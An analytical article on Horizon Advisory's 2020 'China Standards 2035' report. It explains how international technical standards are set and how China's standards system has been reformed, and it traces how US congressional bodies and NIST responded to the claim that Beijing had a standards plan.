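# Horizon Advisory's "China Standards 2035" report and the debate over Beijing's standards strategy

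## Technical standards and the Chinese project named China Standards 2035

China Standards 2035 was a two-year research project on how China should write and use technical standards. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the agency that manages the country's national standards, began it in 2018 with the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The project drew wide attention in April 2020, when the consultancy Horizon Advisory described it as a bid for power over 5G, artificial intelligence and other technologies. Many writers now use the name for China's whole standards strategy. The debate that followed is largely about who approves a standard and who has to follow it.

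### What a standard does

A technical standard is an agreed specification for how to build a product or carry out a process, or for how well either must perform. Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, give the shipping container as an example. Because containers come in agreed dimensions, a crane in one port can lift a container packed on another continent, and containers from different owners can be stacked on the same ship.

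Specialists call a standard "de jure" when a standards body has approved it. A design can become a "de facto" standard without such approval if so many buyers choose it that other firms have to build around it. In practice the two routes mix. When ISO's committee on containers could not agree on a single specification, it published several and let the market choose. In mobile telephony, companies fought what the industry called standards wars for decades, backing rival systems such as GSM and CDMA to protect their market share, before most of the work moved into a shared forum.

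Despite its name, a de jure standard usually has no legal force. A manufacturer may ignore it, but its products may then not fit with anyone else's. State agencies, by contrast, issue regulations and penalise those who disobey them. Governments can turn standards into regulations, however. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the standards of its telecommunications standards arm, ITU-T, are non-mandatory until countries adopt them in national law. A World Trade Organization agreement also requires member countries to use international standards in preference to domestic ones when products must meet a standard to enter their markets, so a voluntary standard can matter a good deal to an exporter who never agreed to it.

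### From proposal to standard

ISO and IEC, the two largest general standards bodies, have national standards organisations as their members, and SAC represents China in both. According to ISO, when a member proposes a new standard, the relevant technical committee's "participating members", the countries that have signed up to work on that subject, have three months to vote on it. A majority must approve the proposal, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. Those experts form a working group and revise the draft until they agree on a technical solution. They act independently rather than as representatives of their countries. The committee's members then give their national positions on the draft and seek consensus.

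The text then goes to all of ISO's members, first for a three-month ballot with comments and later for a final two-month yes-or-no vote. To pass either ballot, it needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. In a committee with 30 participating members, 20 must vote yes, and if 60 countries vote altogether, 16 no votes are enough to send the text back. One national member holds each committee's secretariat, which administers the committee's work and has some influence over the agenda.

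ITU-T is part of a United Nations agency whose full members are governments. According to ITU's *Membership*, the agency has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also take part. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, not SAC, represents China there. Companies that join as "sector members" can submit proposals to any of the study groups that do the technical work, but their role in approval depends on the subject. Fishman (2014) describes two approval routes in *Annex to Guidelines on the Establishment of a National Standardization Secretariat*. For a text with policy or regulatory implications, ITU asks only governments whether the study group may consider approving it at its next meeting. Other drafts go out for a four-week "last call", in which companies may also comment. If nobody comments, the draft becomes a standard. Otherwise,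 the experts revise it, a three-week review follows, and any remaining dispute goes to the study group. According to CADE's guide *International Telecommunication Union*, most decisions are made by broad agreement, although only states may vote on certain matters.

Companies hold the votes in 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India run it, and a company that belongs to one of them can join 3GPP in its own right. Under 3GPP's working procedures (2025), each group must first seek consensus. If that fails, the chair may call a vote. A proposal then needs 71 per cent of the votes cast, so 30 opponents among 100 voters can block it. Each member has one vote, but a large corporation can hold several memberships through its subsidiaries. This is presumably why the rules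 cap a corporate group at 16 votes in a ballot, and at 8 through any one of the seven partners. The partners then turn the finished specifications into their own standards.

### How a standard earns money

Drafting a standard takes years of engineers' time, and patents are one reason companies pay for it. Suppose a firm patents a way of correcting errors in a radio signal and proposes it to a committee, which writes it into the specification for a phone standard. The patent is now "standard-essential", meaning that nobody can build a compliant phone without using the invention, and the firm can charge other manufacturers royalties. The firm also has a head start because its own products already work the way the standard requires. It gets neither benefit if no one adopts the standard. The ITU asks contributors to disclose relevant patents early.

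China has mostly paid royalties on standardised technology rather than collected them. Seaman (2020), in *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization*, wrote that China's failure to offer competitive technology during the telecoms standards wars cost it tens of billions of dollars in royalties. KAN's *China*, an article from a German commission on occupational safety and standards, ranked the country as the world's second-largest payer of licence fees. A popular Chinese saying places companies that make products at the bottom, those that make technology in the middle and those that make standards at the top.

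### China's five kinds of standards

Private organisations write most standards in Europe and the United States, whereas China built its system around the state. For decades, Chinese law provided for only four of today's five kinds of standards. A revised law that took effect in January 2018 added the fifth, for standards written by industry groups.

| Kind | Who controls it | Position under the 2018 law |
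|---|---|---|
| National | SAC | Mandatory or voluntary |
| Sectoral | The ministry responsible for the industry | Voluntary only |
| Local | Local authorities | Voluntary only |
| Association | Industry groups | Newly recognised in law |
| Enterprise | The individual company | Carried over from the old system |

SAC's control is looser than it appears in the table. It approves projects and sets the overall strategy, but technical committees of public and private experts write the national and sectoral standards. Those committees report to ministries. For example, an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the working group on artificial intelligence. Seaman cites a 2017 count of 277 institutions that research standardization, 85 of them provincial or municipal, and describes bureaucratic rivalry among the many bodies involved.

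Sheehan and Feldgoise date the overhaul of this system to 2014. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a reform plan in March 2015. The system had become cluttered under a 1989 law, with as many as 150,000 standards, about seven times the European Union's total, and some mandatory standards that contradicted each other. The government consulted the American, German, British and French standards organisations, and in late 2017 the legislature passed a revised version of that law, which abolished mandatory sectoral and local standards. Officials also planned to cut the number of mandatory national standards from 3,000 to 1,500.

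Analysts disagree about how far this change loosened state control. Seaman sees a hybrid system in which market initiative and state control are in tension. Clingendael, the Dutch institute of international relations, sees the change as a way to strengthen a state-centred system by bringing in technical expertise that only industry has. After the change, applications for association standards rose sharply, partly because companies could collect financial incentives for filing an application, whether or not anyone adopted the standard.

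According to IRSEM (2020), a French defence research institute, the reforms ran alongside Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy that the State Council released in May 2015. The strategy aimed to move China from assembling goods into advanced manufacturing in ten fields, including information technology, aerospace and new-energy vehicles, and it gave standards a prominent place.

### The project before the controversy

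The fullest early record in English comes from the office of the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. In January 2018 SESEC learned that SAC was preparing a standards strategy under the slogan "One Strategy, Two Actions and Three Projects", in which China Standards 2035 was the strategy. The actions and projects were fairly routine: benchmarking, upgrading old standards, piloting new ones for emerging industries, and arranging for China and other countries to recognise each other's standards.

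The research formally began on 1 March 2018 with a meeting at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the country's highest honorary and advisory body in engineering. SAC and the quality-inspection agency that then supervised it had commissioned the academy's research. Academy vice-president Zhao Xiangeng led the project group, with SAC vice-administrator Yu Xinli as his deputy. USITO's *CAE Commences Research on China Standards 2035*, a short notice from an American technology industry office, gives the same starting date and two-year schedule.

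The researchers had four tasks. The first three were to define the place and goals of standardization in national strategy, to study the structure of China's standards system, including its methods and how to evaluate it, and to work out how standards could support "high-quality development", the official phrase for growth through higher-value industries. The fourth concerned military and civilian standards, which China wanted to unify where it could. Seaman, writing just before the project ended, called the fourth task worrying and noted that the fusion of civilian and military development had already caused a stir in Washington.

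The project team spent much of the two years consulting. SESEC (2019) reported that by December 2019 the team had visited more than 20 provinces, talked to 100 enterprises and held more than 50 symposiums, as well as over 100 seminars and meetings. Dozens of the academy's members and more than 300 experts from research institutions had contributed. The team had also discussed standards strategy with ISO, IEC and national bodies abroad, including those of the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, so the organisations that China would be competing with knew about the project.

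A central domestic proposal in the draft outline that came out of this work was to cut the five kinds of standards to two, national and association. Ministries and local governments would lose the sectoral and local standards they controlled, which would disappear as separate categories. KAN instead describes the two remaining kinds as standards of national relevance and standards of global relevance, with associations, technology alliances and other institutions developing the global ones. Both accounts describe two kinds of standards and a larger role for associations, but SESEC's summary does not mention the international purpose that KAN attributes to the associations' standards.

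Internationally, the outline called for China to take a greater part in writing and revising standards, align its strategy with those of ISO and IEC, and improve communication on standards with Europe, North America, other regions and the countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Seaman also describes an emphasis on spreading Chinese standards abroad and on fields that did not yet have settled standards.

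The project's stated product was a research report, which would not have the force of policy. The report was due by the end of January 2020 and would advise the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council on carrying out a standardization strategy. According to SESEC (2021), the team held its concluding meeting on 14 January 2020 and presented a plan there for a second phase of research. The participants took their findings to the State Council early that year, KAN reported, but more than a year later the project group had still not published an official final report. Outsiders had to rely on summaries like SESEC's to learn what the project had recommended.

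## What Horizon Advisory argued, and what the Chinese documents say

On 14 April 2020, about three months after the project team's concluding meeting, Horizon Advisory published *China Standards 2035: Beijing's Platform Geopolitics and "Standardization Work in 2020"*. The firm's co-founders, Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, wrote the report. Their firm advises on what China's approach to geopolitics implies for others, according to their biographies from the University of Rome Tor Vergata. They had already made their case on 11 April in an article for the technology news site TechCrunch.

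The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, where de La Bruyère is a visiting fellow, credits her with the first Western analysis to document a "China Standards 2035 national plan", but SESEC had followed the project since January 2018. Horizon Advisory added an interpretation of the project's purpose and based much of it on the 2020 Key Points, the work programme that SAC had issued in March.

### The argument in six premises

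Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Emerging technologies such as 5G and artificial intelligence do not have settled rules yet, so the rules of the world economy are open.
2. Whoever sets the standards for these technologies gains lasting power, including the power to coerce those who depend on them.
3. Beijing has pursued this power since 2001.
4. China Standards 2035 is the industrial plan for obtaining it, and succeeds Made in China 2025.
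5. The 2020 Key Points reveal what the plan contains: standards for emerging industries, "virtual" systems such as social credit (China's schemes for rating the trustworthiness of people and companies) and the logistics platform LOGINK, and a drive to take Chinese standards abroad.
6. Beijing is exploiting COVID-19 to speed the plan up.

Horizon Advisory calls this way of seeking power "platform geopolitics". A state controls the networks, platforms and standards that others depend on, and gains influence from their dependence. De La Bruyère (2020) explained her view of how this works in *China's Strategic Aims in Africa*, her testimony of 8 May to a commission that advises the US Congress on China. She began with a Chinese principle called "Two Markets, Two Resources", official strategy since the late 1990s. In her reading, Beijing protects its own market and resources while gaining access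 to everyone else's, and can do so because it directs its companies towards national goals, whereas foreign companies each follow their own short-term interests.

In her account, China first becomes an African country's main trading partner, then uses that position to invest in its ports, railways and payment systems. The investment brings Chinese specifications, from rail gauges to financial technology. Africa is large enough for its choices to affect which systems the rest of the world uses. If African governments adopted China's standards for financial technology, she suggested, Beijing might draw on their support to spread its digital currency, as it already draws on their support at the United Nations. She also imagined an American electric-vehicle maker that depends on Chinese-controlled minerals and must therefore build its cars to standards set in Beijing.

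Claims about China's plan to acquire that much power are easier to check than claims that standards can confer it, because the Chinese government has published many of the relevant documents.

### A work programme of 117 items

SAC issues a work programme every year. The English copy of the 2020 Key Points from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs to 117 items, and the ones that bear most directly on Horizon Advisory's reading are these:

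| Items | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | China Standards 2035, as research for a later outline |
| 5, 56, 99, 101, 109 | Military and civilian standards |
| 38 | Rural toilets |
| 55 | Artificial intelligence and 5G, together |
| 80, 81 | Turning Chinese standards into international ones |
| 85 | The Belt and Road Initiative |
| 86–89 | Adopting foreign standards in China |

The first item counts against the claim that China Standards 2035 was already an industrial plan. SAC treated the project as a source of findings for an outline that officials had yet to write. USCBC, an association of American companies that do business in China, also calls it a "strategic research program" in *Standards Setting in China*. According to USCBC, the two-year project concluded in January 2020 with the launch of another research project, "National Standardization Strategic Development Research".

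De La Bruyère nevertheless described to the commission a single Chinese plan with a "Made in China 2025 phase" and an "emerging China Standards 2035 phase". She also listed China Standards 2035 among state plans that favour areas such as fertilisers, electronics and fuel-efficient vehicles and call for "leapfrogs" over foreign industry. Her audience could not check that description against the project's final report because the researchers had not published it.

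But she was not alone in calling it a plan. Two weeks after Horizon Advisory's report came out, Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported in *Chinese standards going global an unavoidable trend* (2020) that China was about to release "an industrial plan" for next-generation technology standards. Finadium's *China Standards 2035 are the "real key" to Sino-US tech competition*, an extract from a translated Chinese commentary, called it a 15-year "national grand strategy". Both appeared after the foreign coverage had begun, and the commentary remarked that the Key Points had received little attention in the Chinese press and a great deal abroad. Its writer may have been repeating a foreign interpretation back to Chinese readers. Even so, it is hard to blame Horizon Advisory for using a label that a Chinese state newspaper also used.

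Horizon Advisory's use of an annual programme as a guide to the project was also understandable. When a journalist writing for KAN asked the Chinese embassy in Berlin about China Standards 2035 a year later, the embassy declined to comment directly and pointed to SAC's programme for 2021, which had 90 points and covered subjects including carbon emissions and the revival of rural areas.

About a tenth of the 2020 programme, items 78 to 89 of 117, covers international work. Four of those twelve items involve bringing standards into China from other countries rather than spreading Chinese standards abroad. Much of the rest of the programme is domestic, including an item on rural toilets. The Chinese commentary lists nine groups of standards that SAC wanted to strengthen, including agriculture, food quality, services, the environment, advanced manufacturing, and a group for information technology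 and biotechnology. It names blockchain, the Internet of Things, cloud computing, big data, 5G and artificial intelligence as key areas, though the last two share a single item in the programme's numbered list.

Counting items is a crude way to measure importance, because a single instruction to turn national standards into international ones could matter more to foreign governments than fifty items on domestic matters such as toilets. Items 80 and 81 contain that aim, and item 85 extends the work to the Belt and Road countries. SESEC (2020), which summarised the Key Points for European standards bodies within weeks of their release, also picked out a promise to propose "Chinese solutions" for improving how international standards organisations govern themselves. The five military-civilian items give some support to de La Bruyère's view that Beijing combines security and commercial aims.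 Horizon Advisory was right that the programme contains these ambitions, but wrong to present them as the essence of a document that is mostly about running a large country's standards system.

### The pandemic and the date of 2001

The evidence for the COVID-19 claim is weaker. The phrase "seize the opportunity", which Horizon Advisory quoted, does not appear in ANSI's English copy of the Key Points. This does not prove a misquotation, because the firm made its own translation and also drew on other Chinese documents. The Key Points do address the pandemic, listing epidemic prevention and control first among the nine groups of standards.

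In her testimony, de La Bruyère said Chinese planning was "explicit" about the opportunity the crisis offered, and cited her firm's March 2020 report. She also quoted Chinese scholars who described how China had expanded in Africa after the attacks of September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Those scholars wrote between 2015 and 2019, and their subject was investment and cooperation, not technical standards. Their work makes it plausible that Chinese officials would look for an opening in 2020, but cannot show that they did.

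Nothing in the timetable suggests acceleration. SAC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering set the two-year research schedule in 2018. The finished strategy was expected by the end of 2020, according to the Chinese commentary, but it came out in October 2021.

An annual programme cannot settle whether Beijing has sought power through standards since 2001. *Standardization in China*, a background paper for a 2025 World Bank report, divides the history into three periods: China adopted international standards from 1978 to 2000, caught up with foreign standard-setters from 2001 to 2015, and has since become an important standard-setter itself. On this chronology, 2001 was a turning point, but it began a period of catching up. Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021), in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, add that in the 1990s and early 2000s China deliberately wrote domestic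 standards that differed from international ones to keep foreign technology out. De La Bruyère could reply that a protected home market is half of "Two Markets, Two Resources", but shutting foreign firms out of China falls far short of setting standards for other countries.

China's ambition to shape international standards is much easier to document from the mid-2010s. Ray Bowen, of the firm Pointe Bello, told the same congressional commission about speeches from 2014 to 2016 attributed to Xi Jinping. In them, Xi argued that China had to become a rule-maker to become a leading nation, and called standards the "first chess move" of global expansion. The State Council's 2015 reform plan set a goal of taking a greater lead in international standards organisations by 2020. Horizon Advisory was right that the ambition predated China Standards 2035, but these sources fit a starting date around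 2014 better than 2001.

### The strategy that came out in 2021

According to China Policy's *China Standards 2035 stresses market-driven standards*, international observers widely expected a document on a par with Made in China 2025. On 10 October 2021, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the National Standardization Development Outline. Horizon Advisory had therefore been right that a national strategy was coming. The Chinese research probably contributed to it, since KAN had reported earlier that year that the State Council was discussing an unpublished paper on the subject as a template.

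The *National Standardization Development Outline* (2021), translated into English by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out a broad strategy with mostly administrative targets. By 2025 China was to cut the average time for writing a national standard to under 18 months and set up more than 50 "standards innovation bases". The government and the market were to become equal sources of standards. By 2035 the system was to be "market-driven and government-guided", with companies as its mainstay.

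Sheehan and colleagues take the larger role that formula gives industry seriously, but they expect companies' expertise to strengthen a system that remains centred on the state. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, also expected the state-centred approach to persist. The formula can sound like a retreat by the state, but it hardly counts against de La Bruyère, because it is close to one she had attributed to Beijing the year before, "State-led, enterprise-driven". It does mean that the number of companies on a committee does not show how much the state directs them.

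The Chinese documents do include international aims, though fairly general ones. Sheehan and colleagues point to plans to align standards more closely among the Belt and Road countries, expand dialogue with the BRICS group and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, and make a push in ISO. DGAP reports that China also intended to attract international standards consortia and to open its domestic standard-setting further to foreign-owned companies.

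The best-known number in the Outline is 85 per cent, but accounts differ on what it measures. Sheehan and colleagues describe a target for aligning 85 per cent of China's domestic standards with international ones. In CSET's translation, the "conversion rate of international standards" must exceed 85 per cent. China could meet this second target by adopting 86 of every 100 international standards, however many purely Chinese standards it also kept, and still miss the first. Sheehan and colleagues advise against putting much weight on the figure, because officials can easily stretch what counts as international or as aligned, and Sheehan and Feldgoise later called the goal unrealistic for the foreseeable future. KAN quotes an estimate by Germany's mechanical engineering association that China's adoption of ISO and IEC standards fell from 35 per cent in 2010 to 24 per cent in 2019.

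A country would have little reason to set such a target if it wanted only to impose its own rules, but it might gladly do so if it expected to write more of the international standards itself. Sheehan and colleagues suggest that this possibility is why foreign governments that would once have welcomed the promise now view it with suspicion.

The Outline also points to a motive that plays little part in Horizon Advisory's argument, which is to upgrade industry at home. Chinese officials set standards high enough that manufacturers have to improve their processes. "We need better quality and therefore higher technical standards," one official told the researcher Tim Rühlig, whom Sheehan and colleagues quote. Much of the activity that looks like preparation for competition abroad may have this domestic purpose. The approach may also backfire, since standardising a technology too early can tie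 a country's own producers to a design that soon goes out of date.

More specific plans followed the Outline. A five-year plan for national standards, which CSET also translated, gave more detail on particular technologies. In August 2023 the industry and science ministries, the energy administration and SAC issued a plan for new industries, which SESEC translated as *Implementation Plan of Standardization for Emerging Industries (2023-2035)* (2023). Its focus on emerging industries and its end date of 2035 make it closer than the Outline to what Horizon Advisory had described in April 2020, though it came out more than three years later and under a different name.

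### Why the project lost its central reform

Between the research project and the Outline, Chinese officials fought over the recommendations. Sheehan and colleagues report "fierce resistance", especially from other ministries and local standardization bureaus, which thought the plan would take away their power to set standards. Sheehan and Feldgoise also describe intense infighting and conclude that the government never fully adopted the recommendations.

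The resistance is easy to understand, because the draft outline proposed abolishing sectoral and local standards. Officials in provincial standards bureaus had reason to oppose that, whatever their views on China's place in the world. The opponents seem to have won, at least for now. DGAP found that the 2021 Outline included neither the earlier ideas for streamlining the system nor the "BRI Regional Standards Forum", the project's idea for a new international standards body that China would have dominated. DGAP cautioned that officials might still be discussing both.

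This history weakens the idea that the Chinese state is carrying out a single plan, because ministries that cannot agree on who writes standards in China are poorly suited to running a coordinated campaign abroad. But the dispute that Sheehan and his co-authors describe was about power inside China, and they do not report that any ministry objected to more Chinese influence in ISO or along the Belt and Road. The regional forum is the only large international idea known to have dropped out, and DGAP does not explain why.

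Clingendael reached almost the opposite conclusion in a 2025 report. It credits initiatives "such as 'China Standards 2035'" with helping China to align companies, state institutions and diplomacy behind the goal of embedding Chinese standards in the world economy. Part of the disagreement is about what the name refers to. Sheehan and Feldgoise mean a research project whose recommendations met opposition, while Clingendael seems to mean the general direction of Chinese policy since 2018. Beijing can fail to adopt the project's main reform and still follow the policy that inspired it.

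### Wilson's reply: exhortation and propaganda

Naomi Wilson, who was responsible for Asia policy at the Information Technology Industry Council, criticized the alarm on different grounds. The council is a trade association whose members have a commercial interest in keeping standards bodies open to everyone. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, written before the Outline came out, Wilson accepted that a plan was coming but thought Americans took such plans too literally. She argued that Made in China 2025 had been "more of a pre-game motivational speech than a directive", meant to inspire Chinese companies, and that China Standards 2035 followed the same model. She saw its benchmarks, such as a larger number of Chinese standards accepted internationally, as partly inspiration and partly "chest-puffing propaganda".

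Wilson's account is hard to reconcile with that of Sheehan and his co-authors, although they all argue for calm. If the plan was mostly a speech, it is odd that ministries fought so hard over it. They evidently believed that the recommendations could take away their powers. Wilson's description fits the international slogans better than the domestic reforms.

Exhortation can also have material effects in China. Wilson herself noted that Made in China 2025 came with subsidies, and that the government pays companies for the number of contributions they make to standards bodies, not their quality. The International Trade Administration's *China National Standardization Development*, a US government summary of the Outline, lists subsidies for standards work, particularly on emerging technologies. Sheehan and colleagues write that when the central leadership issues a document of this kind, officials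 tend to see a chance to prove themselves and companies a chance to make money, so both look for something they can present as a contribution to the national goal. The result may be wasteful and badly coordinated, but it puts more Chinese participants on more committees.

### A disputed project and a lasting aim

Horizon Advisory's best defence is that its critics have refuted its claim about a project, but not its more important claim that Beijing wants a leading role in international standards. Officials who share a goal can still disagree about how to pursue it, as those in the American government constantly do. The wish for a leading role appears in the speeches of 2014 to 2016 and the reform plan of 2015, which came before the project, and in the Outline and the plan of 2023, which came after it. It has not faded since. In 2026 ANSI reported on standardization's place in China's new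 five-year plan, which runs to 2030, and on draft rules for how Chinese organisations take part in ISO and IEC. De La Bruyère has also kept to her general argument. Her opening chapter in *China's Digital Ambitions* (2022), a book she wrote with Samantha Hoffman, Karen Sutter and others, presents China's digital strategy as a bid for "a new type of geopolitical power".

The defence works, but it requires dropping the claim that an industrial plan already existed in April 2020 and that SAC's work programme had revealed its contents. It also makes the argument depend more on the second premise, because many governments would like their companies to write more of the world's standards. China's wish to do so is alarming only if success would give Beijing the lasting, coercive power that Horizon Advisory described.

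## How the claim was taken up in Washington

Congress's advisers were already studying China's standards policy as a threat before Horizon Advisory published its report on 14 April 2020, so the firm's influence is hard to measure. Some people in Washington cited the report or quoted its authors. More used the name China Standards 2035 without mentioning the firm, and others raised concerns that predated the report.

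### The hearing that came first

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. It planned a hearing for 13 March 2020 on China's promotion of "alternative global norms and standards", with one panel on technology. According to the Commission's hearing record, *A 'China Model?'* (2020), the Capitol grounds closed to the public because of COVID-19, so the Commission collected written testimony and asked its follow-up questions in writing. It held a roundtable on 27 April, but only for the first panel, on whether a "China model" existed.

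The three witnesses on technology were Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, Ray Bowen of Pointe Bello, and Naomi Wilson, who argued elsewhere that Americans took Chinese plans too literally. The Commission therefore had both an alarmed and a sceptical reading of China's standards policy a month before Horizon Advisory published its report.

In *Beijing's Promotion of PRC Technical Standards*, testimony dated 6 March, Bowen (2020) had already made much the same argument as Horizon Advisory, whose premise was that whoever sets the standards gains lasting power. He described "China Standard 2035" as a "nascent action plan" that would probably help officials and companies under Communist Party control to dictate technical standards. He also argued that countries that set the standards for emerging technologies would own the intellectual property and control the supply chains. If the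 world's networks came to depend on Chinese 5G, he wrote, Beijing could control other countries' access to equipment and services they needed.

Bowen and Horizon Advisory disagreed about how the pandemic would affect the plan's timing. Bowen understood that the plan's developers had meant to present it to the party's Central Committee in January, and he expected publicity around the March meeting of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He thought the rollout might slip because the outbreak had delayed that meeting. Horizon Advisory argued that Beijing would use the outbreak to move faster, but Bowen's view of the timetable was closer to what happened.

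### A phrase for the headlines

Horizon Advisory's influence is easiest to see in the press. On 26 April, Kharpal (2020), in *Power is 'up for grabs'*, reported for the business news outlet CNBC that China was about to release a 15-year blueprint for setting global standards. The headline quoted Horizon Advisory's Emily de La Bruyère, who told CNBC that new technological systems would define the coming era and that nobody yet knew who would lead them, so "power in the world is up for grabs". The article therefore gave readers the firm's interpretation of the plan along with the news of it.

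Kharpal also reported that experts widely saw China Standards 2035 as the next step after Made in China 2025. The comparison soon became common, so its use is poor evidence that one writer had read another.

Some later commentators were more cautious about the plan but still worried about China. In *The Measure of a Country*, an August article for the security website War on the Rocks, Morrissey and Givens (2020) called China Standards 2035 "an aggressive strategy" and thought standardization might prove the most consequential competition between the United States and China. They also warned that wrangling among Chinese standards officials could keep the plan from emerging as expected, and that it would almost certainly not bring immediate, dramatic change. They thought China was unlikely to want to undo the way international standardization works. Observers abroad could therefore see, within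 months of Horizon Advisory's report, the dispute among Chinese ministries that later stripped the project of its main reform.

### Two reports to Congress

The clearest citation of Horizon Advisory's report in an official Washington record is a footnote to the 8 May testimony of de La Bruyère, who co-wrote the report. The Commission therefore had the reference seven months before it published its annual report.

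House Republicans had set up a China Task Force on 7 May. Its chairman, Michael McCaul, wrote that the Republican leader had been discussing such a group for more than six months, so the idea was older than Horizon Advisory's report. Democrats declined to join. The fifteen Republican members consulted more than 130 people and published over 400 recommendations in September.

Standards were a small part of this. In its executive summary, the China Task Force (2020) proposed stronger trade ties with allies "to establish U.S. standards" and a group of ten leading democracies to develop and deploy 5G. The summary does not mention China Standards 2035. McCaul said the pandemic had woken Americans up to a danger that he and others had "been talking about for some time". This long-standing concern reached a larger audience in 2020, but there is no visible sign that Horizon Advisory's report contributed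 to it.

*The China Model*, a section of the Commission's December 2020 report, calls China Standards 2035 a draft 15-year plan "not yet released to the public." The commissioners expected it to do for standards what Made in China 2025 had done for emerging technology. Their endnote cites Bowen, a witness who wrote before Horizon Advisory did. None of the endnotes to the pages on standards cites Horizon Advisory, even though de La Bruyère had also testified to the Commission. The Commission may still have absorbed the firm's framing from the press.

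The commissioners warned that Chinese influence could let inferior technologies become dominant, and that American firms might have to adapt to Chinese standards and pay licence fees to sell in other countries. But they also reported that China led 64 technical committees and subcommittees in ISO and 11 in IEC, while the United States led 104 and 26. The Commission judged that China's cash rewards for getting standards adopted were generally "more of a nuisance than a threat" to American economic interests, because other countries quickly rejected the weak proposals that resulted.

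The Commission's *2020 Report to Congress* proposed a modest remedy, asking Congress to hold hearings on whether to create an interagency committee on technical standards. It ranked this among the ten most important of its 19 recommendations. Political appointees from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and from the White House science office would sit on the committee. They would identify the standards that mattered most to security and competitiveness, coordinate the government's work on them, work with companies and allies, advise on funding and report to Congress each year.

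De La Bruyère had suggested in May that a small new body, reporting directly to the President, design the whole American response to China. The commissioners' committee would have dealt only with standards, drawn on existing departments, and left the drafting of standards to industry. Their proposal shows no sign that they used her testimony.

### Section 9414 and the study it ordered

Congress addressed the concern in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, which took effect in January 2021. Section 9414 required an outside study of how Chinese policies and coordination among Chinese companies affect the international bodies that set standards for emerging technologies. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that supports American participation in standards bodies, to commission the study.

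NIST began looking for contractors on 12 May 2021, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. In June it gave the work without competitive bidding to Makwa Global, which subcontracted it to the Center for Intelligence Research and Analysis at Exovera, a research company.

To inform the study, NIST also asked the public for evidence. In NIST's *Study on People's Republic of China (PRC) Policies and Influence* (2021), a notice of 4 November with a deadline of 6 December, the agency put five matters to companies, researchers and anyone else who wished to reply:

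1. China's participation in international standards bodies over the previous ten years, including its leadership posts and the quality of its contributions.
2. The effect on those bodies of China's strategy "as identified in the 'China Standards 2035' plan".
3. Whether standards for certain emerging technologies were being designed to promote China's interests, as expressed in Made in China 2025, to the exclusion of others.
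4. What China's past conduct suggested about its likely behaviour in fields such as artificial intelligence and quantum information science, and the possible consequences.
5. How the United States could reduce China's influence and strengthen its own participation.

The first question is open, since a respondent could answer that Chinese participation had been valuable. NIST also invited comments on how far China had carried out its strategy. But the second question presupposes that China Standards 2035 is a plan with known contents, and the fifth presupposes that Chinese influence should be reduced.

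In the notice's background section, NIST wrote that China Standards 2035 "will lay out a blueprint" for the Chinese state and the country's big technology firms to follow in writing standards for the rest of the world. This was already out of date, because Beijing had published the National Standardization Development Outline 25 days earlier. NIST's sentence is almost word for word the same as one in *What is the China Standards 2035 Plan*, a China Briefing explainer for foreign businesses. China Briefing was still expecting the plan's release, so its article probably came first, though both may have drawn on another source. NIST did not cite Horizon Advisory or any other source for the idea of a blueprint for global standards, which had become common knowledge by late 2021.

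The finished study, *A New "Great Game?": China's Role in International Standards for Emerging Technologies*, is dated 31 August 2022. According to Exovera, it describes how China tries to keep its own interests "paramount" in international standards and makes recommendations for the US government. Two of its findings drew particular attention in Congress. The analysts reported that research institutes with ties to the People's Liberation Army, China's military, had taken part in the country's standards work and had produced standards. They also reported that members of global standards bodies had rejected "New IP", a proposal from the Chinese company Huawei, and gave this as an example of the limits on China's influence.

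The second finding counts against the view that a large Chinese presence brings control. Huawei's proposal failed. It was for a new internet protocol, the basic rules by which data moves between networks, and was one of the most feared Chinese proposals of the period. The Commission had warned in 2020 that it would give internet providers oversight of every connected device.

More than a year later, on 3 November 2023, thirteen House Republicans led by Bill Posey and Science Committee chairman Frank Lucas wrote to NIST to ask what it thought of the study (Members of the U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). They noted, without objecting outright, that NIST had awarded the contract without competition and had neither edited nor reviewed the result. Their complaint, as far as they made one, was that nobody could tell whether NIST supported the findings or would act on them unless Congress told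 it to.

They therefore asked for NIST's opinion of every recommendation and asked whether agencies had the resources to carry them out. They asked about artificial intelligence, which the study had not covered. They also asked whether the United States tracked its own participation and performance in international standards, and by what measures. Supporting the claim that China is gaining influence at America's expense requires figures for both countries, but this basic question was still being asked three and a half years after the alarm began.

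The letter shows how loosely Congress handled the subject. The House members wrote that China's aims were "detailed in" both China Standards 2035 and the 2021 Outline, but China Standards 2035 was a research project, not a published strategy like the Outline. They also explained the "IP" in Huawei's "New IP" as "intellectual property", when it stands for "Internet Protocol".

### The case for restraint

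At a House Science Committee hearing on 17 March 2022, members of both parties argued against overreacting. Thomas and Schwarber (2022) reported the discussion for the American Institute of Physics in *Science Committee Rejects 'Heavy-Handed' Strategies for International Technical Standards*. Haley Stevens, the Democrat who chaired the research subcommittee, said that China and the European Union had both set out to lead in international standards. She called these goals legitimate as long as both kept to a process based on technical merit. She objected to tactics such as coordinated voting for inferior standards that favoured a country's own industry. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Randy Feenstra, likewise defended the company-led American system.

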